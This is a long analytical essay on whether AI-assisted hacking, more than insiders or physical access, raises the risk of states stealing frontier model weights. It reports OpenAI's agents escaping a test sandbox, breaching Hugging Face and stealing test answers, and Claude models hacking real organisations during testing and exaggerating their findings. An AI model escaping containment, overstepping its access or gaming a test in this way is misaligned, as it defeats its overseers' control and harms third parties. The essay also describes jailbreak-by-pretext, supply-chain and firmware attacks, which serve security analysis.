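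In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published research that shows what a well-placed implant could do. It covered attacks through the layers beneath an AI model, such as firmware and memory controllers. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports the firm's warning that a small change in these layers could bias a model towards writing insecure code. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), written for Eclypsium, says that the firm and Nvidia demonstrated such an attack and that ordinary security tools would not detect it. Eclypsium sells protection against these attacks, and its research was about sabotage, not theft. But a component that can change weights in memory can usually read them too, so an attacker could probably use the same access to steal them.

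An attacker can sometimes reach that position without touching the hardware. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security firm runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and other makers. The firm found about 86,000 of these controllers exposed to the internet. A hacker who uses such a flaw gets much of what an intercepted server would provide, and AI is good at finding such flaws. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) groups firmware flaws with counterfeit chips as risks that software security misses. Premise 2 should treat them separately, because a hacker can exploit a firmware flaw from another country,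 while somebody has to make and deliver a counterfeit chip.

### Poisoned software is a different route

Some supply-chain attacks use only malicious code in software that the target downloads, with no equipment involved. One of them reached OpenAI in May 2026.

TanStack is a set of free tools for building web applications, which programmers download from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. A hacking group called TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in how TanStack published its tools to release 84 malicious packages, according to Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that the attackers' code took over the system that was building TanStack's release, so the packages came out through the project's official channel and the group didn't need to steal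 an npm password.

*TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI said it saw unauthorized access and attempts to steal credentials in a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could use. The attackers got some credentials, but OpenAI said it found no compromise of user data, production systems or intellectual property. It required users of its Mac apps to install an update.

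As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the attack got nowhere near the weights. But it got inside a frontier developer through a supplier, and the attackers could do all of it remotely. They had to find a weakness in a publishing system, write malware and sort through what it collected, and AI can speed up each of these tasks. If an attempt fails, a group can try another of the thousands of packages that a developer uses, whereas a spy who opens the wrong crate can't easily open a thousand more.

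Premise 2 is therefore close to true for intercepted hardware but false for poisoned software. The useful test is whether somebody has to handle the equipment, which puts the typewriters and pagers with the physical routes, and TanStack, SolarWinds and the faulty management controllers with remote intrusion.

RAND's two highest-rated supply-chain vectors cover software and services as well as equipment, so AI may be increasing much of the supply-chain risk that RAND's experts had in mind.

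### What limits the physical routes

Money is probably the smallest obstacle for a leading state. *De Volkskrant* was told that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop, which would exceed the budget RAND assumes for a top-priority operation, but two well-known security researchers doubted the figure. Stuxnet's developers also had to work out how to break centrifuges undetected, which a weight thief doesn't. Designing an implant accounts for most of the expense, and installing each one is cheap. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could bug a typewriter in half an hour.

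Discovery is a bigger problem, because it can ruin more than one operation. After an NSA technician found the first typewriter bug in July 1984, the agency knew what to look for. It found five more in the machines it had shipped home, and inspectors it had trained found the other ten in Moscow and Leningrad. When the GRU team abandoned its equipment in The Hague, investigators found records linking the equipment to the Swiss hotel and to another in Kuala Lumpur. A hacker whose attack fails may lose some tools and a zero-day but is safe at home, whereas an officer caught inside an American data centre could go to prison, and the company would immediately start checking its other sites.

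Getting the weights out may be the hardest step. The typewriter bugs handled four bits per character, so even with a very fast typist they would have needed thousands of years to send a terabyte. An implant in an AI server could send data far faster over the company's own network, but it would face the same limits and alarms as a hacker. A radio as fast as good Wi-Fi could send a terabyte in about a day if its signal could get through the server's metal case and the building's walls to a nearby receiver. Otherwise the state needs an insider or another break-in to retrieve the weights on a drive.

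In the two-route model, the argument holds only if *h* is at least 0.875. If a state makes one insider attempt with a 25% chance of success, close access and interdiction together would have to succeed about 83% of the time for *h* to reach that level. If it makes three independent insider attempts at the same odds, close access and interdiction would still have to succeed about 70% of the time.

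The public record doesn't support figures that high. It may well understate what states can do, since the most successful operations stay secret, and the typewriter bugs might have lasted much longer if an ally hadn't found a bug in its own equipment. But those bugs only had to send out a few characters at a time, which is far less data than a model's weights.

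## The case that remote intrusion still matters

If insiders and physical access gave a state at least an 87.5% chance of getting a developer's weights, better hacking could add little. The public record doesn't support a figure that high, so whether a state gets the weights also depends on *r*, its chance of getting them by remote intrusion. Events since 2025 suggest that AI is raising *r*, though how far it can rise depends on the safeguards between a developer's network and the weights.

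### Three researchers inside OpenAI

Frontier developers sell a service over the internet, run forums for customers and give employees tools that link to one another. In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, used such links to get from OpenAI's public forum to its private code in less than 72 hours. They were in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), and needed no help from anyone inside the company.

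Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how the researchers broke into the forum's server with the help of Anthropic's Claude models. A weakness in OpenAI's login system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including staff. One employee's account was linked to OpenAI's internal code repository. The researchers proposed one harmless change there, stopped, and reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed its part about 14 hours later. OpenAI also paid them $6,500, according to The Hacker News.

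The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't get the attack on the forum to work reliably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 while the researchers were still trying, and by the next day the new model had found a way in, according to 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The same researchers went from failure to success against the same defences within about two days. A developer that had tested its network against the models available in June would have learned little about whether it could withstand an attack using July's models.

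The flaw in the forum was an old one, however. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that the makers of the faulty component had fixed it about a year earlier, and that Discourse, the company behind the forum software, hadn't adopted the fix. RAND's experts already thought in 2024 that a crime syndicate could exploit flaws of this kind. The surprise is how little labour it took. Three people working for three days is nine working days, which is less than the several weeks RAND allows a lone OC2 attacker. (These three were skilled professionals, so an average OC2 attacker might not have managed it even with Claude.)

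### A code repository is not the weights

People who accept premise 1 can fairly reply that the researchers didn't show they could steal model weights. The repository holds what the *Journal*'s sources called OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, but people familiar with it said it should not contain weights. To get those, an intruder would still have to find the machines that store them, get permission to read them and move a terabyte out. The researchers tried none of this, so nobody learned how hard it would have been. They say they didn't read the source code, while OpenAI said its review found "limited" reading of the repository's metadata and code changes.

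Earlier intruders also got design details or credentials rather than weights. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* describes a hacker who took details of OpenAI's AI designs from a staff discussion forum but didn't reach the systems that held the code for its GPT models. The TanStack malware of May 2026 stole some credentials. These cases are only weak evidence that the weights are safe from hackers, because none of the intruders is known to have been looking for the weights, and the Hacktron team stopped on purpose.

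A state that reached the repository would probably try to reach the model weights next, and the code could help it find them. Code that loads a model has to specify where the model is, and other files may reveal which accounts can read it.

Suppose a state has a 50% chance of reaching the repository, a 40% chance of getting from there to the weights, and a 50% chance of copying them out before anyone stops it. Its *r* is 10%. If AI doubled only the first chance, *r* would rise to just 20%. If AI also raised the other two to 80%, *r* would be 64%. The Hacktron case is evidence about the first step and gives almost no information about the other two.

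OpenAI may have been an unusually easy target that summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* story, says two employees had warned executives months earlier about the security of its model testing, and that executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) says five people told Reuters that some staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Former employees also said they weren't surprised when OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room. These accounts fit a company with weak defenses against both remote intrusion and insider or physical access, and better hacking makes the least difference at such a company.

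OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that a security audit had found serious problems and that the company had fixed them. In November OpenAI announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The same attack would presumably fail today, but a developer with a public service and a large staff online will keep creating new links of this kind.

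### A state that let Claude do most of the hacking

At least one state has used AI for most of the work of a spying campaign, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

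Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, moving through networks with stolen credentials and sorting the stolen data by its value to a spy service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person then spends two to ten minutes on the results. The group got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

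If skilled labour limited the group, handing 80–90% of the work to AI would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. This weakens the argument that AI cyber advances matter little because top states can already break into any network they care about. AI would give such a state no new ability, but would let it target more networks.

The 80–90% figure is uncertain, though. Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* reports that outside researchers doubted it. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere. The figure also counts tasks without accounting for their difficulty, and choosing the target and deciding what to take may have mattered more than hours of scanning. Anthropic itself says that Claude often exaggerated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't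 work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so people had to check everything.

Most of the 30 targets seem to have escaped, either because their defences held or because Anthropic banned the group's accounts in time. The group also relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which may not be enough against a developer at SL3. But it used a 2025 model, and Hacktron's experience suggests that a newer model can make a failed attack succeed.

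### AI agents loose on real networks

AI agents, which are models that take a long series of actions with little supervision, provide better evidence on the steps after a break-in. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and stole the answers to the test.

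Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the models involved was an internal research model OpenAI began testing on 7 May. By 26 May it had exploited a flaw in a file-storage program connected to the test environment. Brockman's post on the incident, *The Defender's Window*, says the agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's production systems, using methods that ranged from previously unknown flaws to credentials. Semafor's *Anthropic says Claude AI model hacked three companies* reports that the agents broke into at least five companies. According to a Bloomberg estimate cited in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the Hugging Face intrusion took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

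Research infrastructure is probably closer to the weights than a code repository is, because researchers need the models they are working on. But these agents started on OpenAI's own computers, and a foreign hacker would first have to gain that access. They were also collecting test answers, which are tiny compared with a set of weights. The incident suggests that AI can move through a developer's network once inside, and the Hacktron case suggests that a small team with AI can get inside. No publicly known operation has combined the two and then copied out a terabyte of data.

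Claude models have also broken into real organisations by accident. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three such incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. They are rare partly because the models weren't supposed to be attacking real systems. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Three is a very small sample, and these may have been ordinary companies with ordinary security, but a weight thief also needs enough time inside a network without anyone noticing.

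Controlled tests should measure the models' hacking ability more cleanly than accidents do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tests them on a simulated company network. AI Learning Hub, a blog, says that their hacking ability has recently been doubling every four months, whereas the institute's estimate at the end of 2025 was seven months. Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for seven months. The blog's account is second-hand, and it notes that a clean simulation lacks the odd configurations and old systems of a real network. But the models coped with several real networks in the accidents of 2026, so that difference is less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier.

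Even so, *r* may still not rise, because defenders have the same models. Brockman thinks companies that act quickly can make the internet safer than it has ever been. The Hacker News reports that Codex Security, an OpenAI tool, scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 10,561 high-severity problems. Hugging Face's monitoring caught OpenAI's agents. But when its security staff tried to analyse the attack with Claude, the models refused because the logs were full of attack commands. Attackers who run their own copy of an open model can remove such refusals.

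A developer could in principle fix flaws faster than states find them, which would lower *r*. But its suppliers' flaws would have to be fixed that quickly too, and Discourse had left a known flaw open for about a year.

### Why a state would try hacking first

A state doesn't have to choose the route with the best chance of success. It can start with the one that costs least to try, and that is usually hacking. Three people working for three days cost far less than the $100,000 that Abouammo allegedly received for information on Twitter users. (Admittedly, the Saudis got what they wanted, and Hacktron got only as far as a code repository.)

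A failed remote intrusion also harms the state behind it less than a failed operation with human agents. The Chinese group that used Claude lost its accounts and some of its secrecy, but nobody arrested its members. Police can arrest an agent, and an agent can change sides, as the GE Aviation engineer did when he helped the FBI catch Yanjun Xu. Captured malware can expose other operations, but a captured agent may know the names of other agents and can testify in court.

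Hacking is somewhat easier to deny than the use of insiders or physical access. The US government has publicly blamed China and Russia for many intrusions, and the accused governments have denied them. A denial is harder to keep up when one of the state's own officers is on trial. AI could make attribution harder if more groups use the same public tools, because investigators often identify hackers by their custom software. However, the group that used Claude exposed its activity to an American company. A state could avoid that by running a model on its own servers.

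American prosecutors say the GRU hacked first and sent officers abroad only when that failed. If states generally work in this order, premise 1 depends on how good hackers are. Take a state with an *r* of 0.2 and an *h* of 0.6 that tries hacking first and uses people only if it fails:

| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the weights by hacking | 20% | 60% |
| Hacking fails, but people succeed | 48% | 24% |
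| Gets nothing | 32% | 16% |
| People's share of successful thefts | 71% | 29% |

When *r* is 0.2, the state gets the weights mainly through people, as in premise 1. When *r* is 0.6, it gets them mainly by hacking, even though its spies are just as good. So AI-automated hacking could make premise 1 false for thefts in the next few years, even if most important past thefts happened through people, which we can't establish from the record.

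Someone who believes premise 1 might answer that, for one of its most important secret projects, a leading state would recruit insiders and hack at the same time, and spend whatever each required. That is plausible for a top-priority operation, but RAND thinks even the most capable states can run only a handful of those a year. In lower-priority operations, a state is likely to try a cheap method that often works before an expensive one.

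Hacking is also attractive because it can be tried repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting the weights, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. An intelligence service can't approach one employee after another like this, because the first one who reports it may end the operation.

The attempts wouldn't be independent, however. A developer that discovers an intrusion fixes the flaw and looks for similar ones, as OpenAI did after Hacktron's report. If each failure made the next attempt a tenth less likely to succeed, 20 attempts would have only a 36% chance of getting the weights, and an unlimited number would have only about a 40% chance. These figures are all invented, but they show why the speed of a developer's response matters. If the developer learns enough from each failed attack, a state can't rely on persistence alone to get the weights. If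 AI keeps finding new kinds of flaws, or nobody notices the failures, the chance of success will be closer to 64%.

### Whether a slow theft delivers an old model

Recruiting an insider takes time that a weight thief may not have. Xu still hadn't obtained the files he wanted when he was arrested in April 2018, about ten months after the GE engineer's talk in China. Planting a new employee could take even longer.

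Anyone can download a model whose developer publishes the weights, and Semafor reports that these open-weight models are now nearly as capable as frontier ones. If the gap were three months, and a stolen model took longer than that to reach the people who wanted it, they might do just as well with a free one.

Comparing released models probably understates what a theft is worth, because a thief might take an unreleased one. If that model were three months ahead of the released ones, it would be about six months ahead of any free model.

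An engineer who takes a year to recruit can still copy the newest model on the day of the theft. Going without a stolen model for that year is a real disadvantage, but the model ages only between the copying and its first use. That delay may be shorter with an insider than with a hacker. An insider can carry a drive abroad in a day or two, while a hacker who copied a terabyte at 100 kilobytes per second to avoid attention would need about 116 days. By then, an open-weight model might have caught up.

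A placed agent can also deliver each new model as it appears. Suppose an agent copies one every three months and has a 25% chance of being caught each time before the copy gets out. On average, the agent would deliver three models before being caught, compared with one from a single hack. Hidden malware could also deliver a series of models if the developer didn't find it or replace the infected machines. The objection that recruiting an agent takes too long is therefore weak for a state that plans years ahead, since it may have started recruiting in 2023.

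The case is much stronger for a state that has to act quickly. A government may suddenly learn that a rival's new model can do something alarming, such as finding flaws in its military systems, and want a copy within weeks. Unless it already has an agent on the right team, it can't get one through insiders in time. Its hackers can start the same day, and with AI, work that once took them weeks may now take hours. In such a crisis *h* could be close to zero, so nearly all of the state's chance would come from hacking.

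### Attackers without first-rate spies

Premise 1 is about top states, but most governments and criminal groups lack comparable spy services. An attacker that can't recruit or plant anyone at a frontier developer has an *h* near zero, so any rise in *r* adds almost its full amount to the attacker's chance of stealing the weights.

AI seems to help such attackers. Anthropic concluded from the Chinese campaign that less experienced groups with fewer resources may now be able to attack on a similar scale. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an unidentified attacker who installed Claude and Codex agents on a compromised server and used them to break into other companies and steal data. The attacker carelessly left prompts in the agents' logs, where investigators found them, but did not need the discipline of a good intelligence service to get results.

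A small improvement can matter a great deal when many attackers have it. If ten weaker states each have an *h* of 1% and an *r* of 2%, the chance that at least one of them gets the weights is 26%. If AI raises each state's *r* to 10%, that chance rises to 68%, even though each state would still fail about nine times in ten.

The ten attempts would not be fully independent, because all the attackers face the same defences. If a developer has blocked every path from its network to the weights, all ten will fail. The chance of a theft therefore depends mostly on whether any path remains open, and the extra attackers raise it by less than calculated.

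Many weaker attackers may also have little reason to steal weights, even though open-weight models make them better at it, because they can use those models instead. Semafor notes that bad actors can easily remove the safeguards against hacking from open-weight models. A criminal group that wants a model for fraud can download one in an afternoon.

This reply is weaker when applied to states. A government that has fallen out with the United States may want the best model for its armed forces but be unable to buy access, and even a few months' advantage could be worth a lot to it. If that government has capable hackers but no agents in San Francisco, a frontier developer has no reason to discount the threat on the grounds that other states can steal weights through insiders or physical access.

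## AI in choosing and approaching people to recruit

A state with good hackers but no agents in San Francisco could also try to recruit agents there. If AI makes recruitment easier, it raises *h*, the chance of theft by human and physical routes, which the two-route model treated as fixed. A developer that felt safer because of premise 2 would then be in more danger than it thought.

### Finding out who has access and who is unhappy

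Some information about who has access to the weights is public. Author lists, conference programmes and LinkedIn profiles show names and rough responsibilities, though not permissions. It is harder for outsiders to tell who might agree to be recruited, because the signs (debts, a divorce, a quarrel with a manager) are mostly in private records.

States have stolen personal records in bulk. The theft of US vetting files discovered in 2015 covered about 21.5 million people, and the forms asked about debts, drug use and relatives abroad. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each person would need about 1,800 working years to get through them, so AI that can read the files makes them more useful. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts how US officials used to explain this theft and the Starwood hotel hack as China storing data for later use. Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt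 University, believes that time has come. His view is an inference from what AI can now do, and nobody has shown publicly that China used the stolen files this way.

Premise 2 is doubtful here even as a claim about hacking alone, because somebody had to break into a network to get those records. An AI developer probably guards its personnel system and internal chat less tightly than its models. An AI agent that got into them might still be far from reaching the weights, but a recruiter could learn from the stolen messages who had just missed a promotion and whose visa was about to expire.

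Language models are good at picking personal facts out of text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, age, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The researchers estimated that people would have taken 240 times as long and cost 100 times as much. However, the correct answers came from people who read the same accounts, so the test covered only what a careful reader could work out.

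Knowing where someone lives is also very different from knowing whether they would betray their employer. There seems to be no public experiment on predicting betrayal, and one would be hard to run because known spies are rare.

AI staff may have motives that a search for debts would miss. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal by a former case officer, notes that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work on AI. Mulligan suggests that American officers tell them only the United States can make sure AI is developed with care. A rival service could turn this around and argue that no single country should control such a technology. Theodore Hall, the Los Alamos physicist, later said he had given the Soviet Union atomic secrets because he feared an American monopoly. Some AI researchers publish their doubts, so a model could find them in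 minutes. (So could the company's security staff, which makes an outspoken critic a riskier choice than a quiet one.)

### The GoLaxy files

The best public evidence that a Chinese contractor uses AI to profile Americans is 399 pages of leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the firm claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 American political and public figures. The files list China's intelligence services, including the Ministry of State Security, among the firm's clients. Former US officials told the newspaper that American agencies had information confirming this.

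GoLaxy's main product is propaganda, but some of its work resembles a recruiter's. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. GoLaxy claimed to have filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. It had about 23 million household registration records for Taiwan from closed databases. It also planned to sort people in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group. A template for the United States covers 10,000 researchers and about 20,000 companies.

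An intelligence service that wanted model weights would have to sort people differently from GoLaxy, which looked for influence and attitudes to China. A data-centre technician with no followers and no known politics could be far more useful to such a service. It is also unclear from the files how detailed the American profiles are. A name, an employer and a birthplace help a service spot a target but hardly help it assess one.

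There are also reasons to doubt the files. GoLaxy told the *Times* that it did no psychological profiling and relied mainly on open-source data. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) could not verify the documents, although Vanderbilt has since published them as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so anyone can now check them. Some pages are sales pitches, whose writers had reason to exaggerate. But most of the dated pages are from 2020 to 2023, so GoLaxy may since have acquired abilities it oversold then.

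Cook suggests in *For Beijing’s Foreign Disinformation, The Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* that GoLaxy's profiles might be used for future espionage. That is plausible given the company's clients, but no public case links any of the profiles to a recruitment attempt.

### Job adverts and first messages

Governments have documented some use of AI to approach potential recruits, but it looks modest so far. On 10 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized 13 websites of fake consulting companies. According to an FBI affidavit, the people behind them had advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on Upwork and other hiring platforms since November 2023. They paid generously for research reports and pressed the writers for "insider" information. They used AI-generated photographs and false or stolen identities. They deny that any foreign government is involved.

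The photographs are the only use of AI in the department's list of the group's methods. A generated face is useful because an image search won't lead to a real person, but stolen photographs worked well enough for years.

A week earlier, the domestic security services of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had issued their first joint bulletin of this kind. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that China's military intelligence services had placed thousands of adverts. The bulletin mainly concerns government and military staff, but the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) also includes others with "classified or privileged information". That group would presumably include an engineer who can read a frontier model's weights.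 FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, treats the seized sites as one example of this wider strategy.

A spy service can get much of the information an AI profile is meant to provide without AI, by placing an advert. Anyone who answers is interested in extra money, and the first report they are paid to write shows how well they follow instructions.

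Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, has warned that foreign officers can use AI to automate conversations, according to Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026), an AI-written summary of a video. AI also removes the odd phrasing that used to give foreign recruiters away. The law firm Steptoe's *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage* reports him as saying that foreign officers already use AI-generated personas. Neither account gives a case in which AI conducted the conversation.

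The nearest documented case to AI-assisted recruitment involved hackers who wanted access to computers rather than to recruit people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that were used for help with phishing and had the hallmarks of work for Chinese intelligence. Their users were interested in Taiwan's chip industry.

### How persuasive the models are

Experiments suggest that AI is about as good as an expert at getting a stranger to take a small first step. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 people. Generic messages got 12% of recipients to click a link. Messages by human experts got 54%, and so did messages that a language model researched, wrote and sent by itself. The model's research on the targets was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. But people often click links without thinking, whereas an insider would have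 to copy a terabyte of weights deliberately.

Conversation is closer to what a recruiter does. Mulligan cites a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts it did about as well as a human. In another 2025 experiment, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, persuaders tried to steer people towards particular quiz answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders with a cash incentive.

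A dossier may not help an AI recruiter as much as Salvi's result suggests. In a far larger study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that tailoring arguments to the individual moved opinions by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade, or prompting it well, had a much larger effect. If this carries over to recruitment, a dossier is mainly useful for deciding whom to approach, and adds little to what the recruiter then says.

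All of these experiments used models that are now well out of date, so they probably understate what AI can do in 2026. However, they measured opinions, quiz answers and clicks, where participants risked almost nothing, while agreeing to steal model weights could mean years in prison. The experiments were also short, whereas Yanjun Xu spent about ten months trying to recruit the GE engineer and failed.

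### Hundreds of conversations at once

Language models might help recruiters most by keeping up contact with a great many people over long periods. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from SCSP, another Washington think tank, draws on workshops with former intelligence officers and AI companies. It argues that AI could manage hundreds of budding relationships at once. That number is conjecture, and the paper's example of a system choosing and befriending a foreign researcher is a fictional scenario set in 2028.

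Intelligence services have said less about their own use. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, William Burns and Richard Moore, wrote in the *Financial Times* that their services used generative AI to summarise material and find key information in large amounts of data. That would help with finding potential recruits, but Burns and Moore didn't mention using AI to talk to them. Mulligan writes explicitly about what case officers should do and makes few claims about what they do now.

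China was already approaching people in large numbers without AI. Germany's domestic intelligence service said in 2017 that Chinese spies had used LinkedIn to contact more than 10,000 Germans. In October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the head of MI5 said that Chinese agents had covertly approached over 20,000 people in Britain online. *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media*, a study by the Finnish research institute FIIA, calls this approach "mass spy recruitment".

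Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China, posted a fake consulting job and received more than 400 CVs. By his account, 90% came from US military and government staff with security clearances. LinkedIn's ordinary recommendation system kept suggesting more people to contact. The court papers describe three Americans who wrote reports for him, two of whom had money problems.

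Yeo had 400 applicants but got little from them. AI might have helped him a good deal, since one man can't cultivate that many people and a language model could at least have kept them all talking. But he was looking for recruits among millions of people with clearances. When the target is perhaps 50 people at one company, holding hundreds of conversations increases the risk of exposure, because colleagues tell each other about them.

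### Suspected Chinese hackers posing as AI insiders

In 2026, hackers approached people who work on AI policy with the patience of a recruiter. The security company Proofpoint attributes the campaigns to a "China-aligned" group that it calls TA419 (*Hallucinating Credibility*, 2026). In July, the hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker, and invited experts to join an AI advisory committee or contribute to a report on export controls (Otto, *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, 2026).

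The hackers sent a link only after someone replied to their first emails, which didn't ask for a password or link to a login page. The link led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page that could capture the login even if the victim used a second security check. In February, the hackers had posed as a senior Anthropic employee who wanted a think-tank analyst's views on the military's use of Claude.

*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group approached fewer than ten people. Proofpoint took this as a sign that the hackers cared about how the United States makes policy rather than about stealing technology. It has not named any victims or said whether the hackers got into any accounts. Proofpoint connects the group to China through the group's malware, servers and choice of targets, but doesn't directly link it to the government. China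 has repeatedly denied hacking accusations.

The hackers wanted logins and did not need a willing agent, so this was not recruitment. No one has reported that they used AI. The case still suggests that hacking and recruiting are less distinct than premise 2 implies, since both can begin with weeks of friendly email to a well-chosen person. If a language model can write those emails, a group that now approaches ten people could approach a thousand.

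Hackers have also targeted AI developers' staff. Fiegerman (2024) reported in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that a suspected China-based group posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed OpenAI employees in 2024. *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (Axios, 2024) reported that, earlier that year, a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation.

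### Trust, meetings and double agents

AI seems least useful near the end of a recruitment, when the target has to decide whether to commit a crime for a stranger. Moore said in 2023 that the bond that lets one person confide in another is "uniquely stubbornly human", and SCSP quotes this with approval. But SCSP contradicts itself, saying both that an algorithm can't build the trust needed to persuade somebody to betray a country and that a digital case officer could build rapport and trust over months of chat. Both claims may be right if trust in a chat partner is enough to persuade somebody to write a paid report on chip policy but not to commit a serious crime.

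Mulligan thinks AI will make people more suspicious of anything on a screen, because it might come from a machine built to persuade. Meeting in person then becomes more valuable, but AI also makes it more dangerous, because it can search camera footage for a known officer and everyone that officer passes. A state that starts more relationships online may therefore have to break off many of them when it needs to send someone to meet the potential recruit.

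Payment is easier to handle from abroad. The affidavit on the fake consulting firms alleges that their operators paid through accounts in false names and used cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from.

The recruiter must also judge whether the recruit is sincere. Mulligan warns that AI helps fabricators, who can use a language model to invent plausible secrets and keep their stories consistent. But model weights are unusually hard to fake, because the buyer can run the file and see what it does. A fabricator could more easily sell false information about a developer's defences. A double agent is worse for the recruiting state, because the FBI doesn't need to supply a real model to arrest the officer who comes to collect it.

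AI could also help judge whether volunteers are sincere. Mulligan cites a laboratory system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy, but expects it to do worse in the field. If 90 of every 100 volunteers are frauds, double agents or otherwise useless, a system with 98% accuracy would still pass about two of them along with about ten good ones, and one of those two might be working with the FBI. Even so, sorting volunteers may be worth more to an intelligence service than finding strangers to recruit, because most of the recent spies in Herbig's database were volunteers.

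### Whether selection was ever the bottleneck

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, ten of whom would be open to recruitment. A state picking a name at random would have a 0.2% chance of finding one of them. If it had a tool that flagged 80% of the willing people and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, it would get a list of 8 real prospects and about 250 false ones. Picking from that list would be about fifteen times better than picking at random from all staff, but only 3.1% of the people on it would be open to recruitment.

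If, as before, each unwilling person has a 10% chance of reporting the approach and so ending the operation, the tool raises the state's chance of reaching a willing employee in time from about 2% to 24%. A gentler approach would help even more. If the recruiter starts with a request so innocent that only 1% of the unwilling report it, the chance with the same tool is 76%. (This assumes that the willing people recognise what they are agreeing to.)

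But most of the 5,000 can't copy the weights. The following table covers only the 50 who can read them, with the same tool and a 10% reporting rate.

| Share of staff open to recruitment | Chance that any of the 50 is open | Chance of a recruit, asking at random | Chance of a recruit with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% | 30% |
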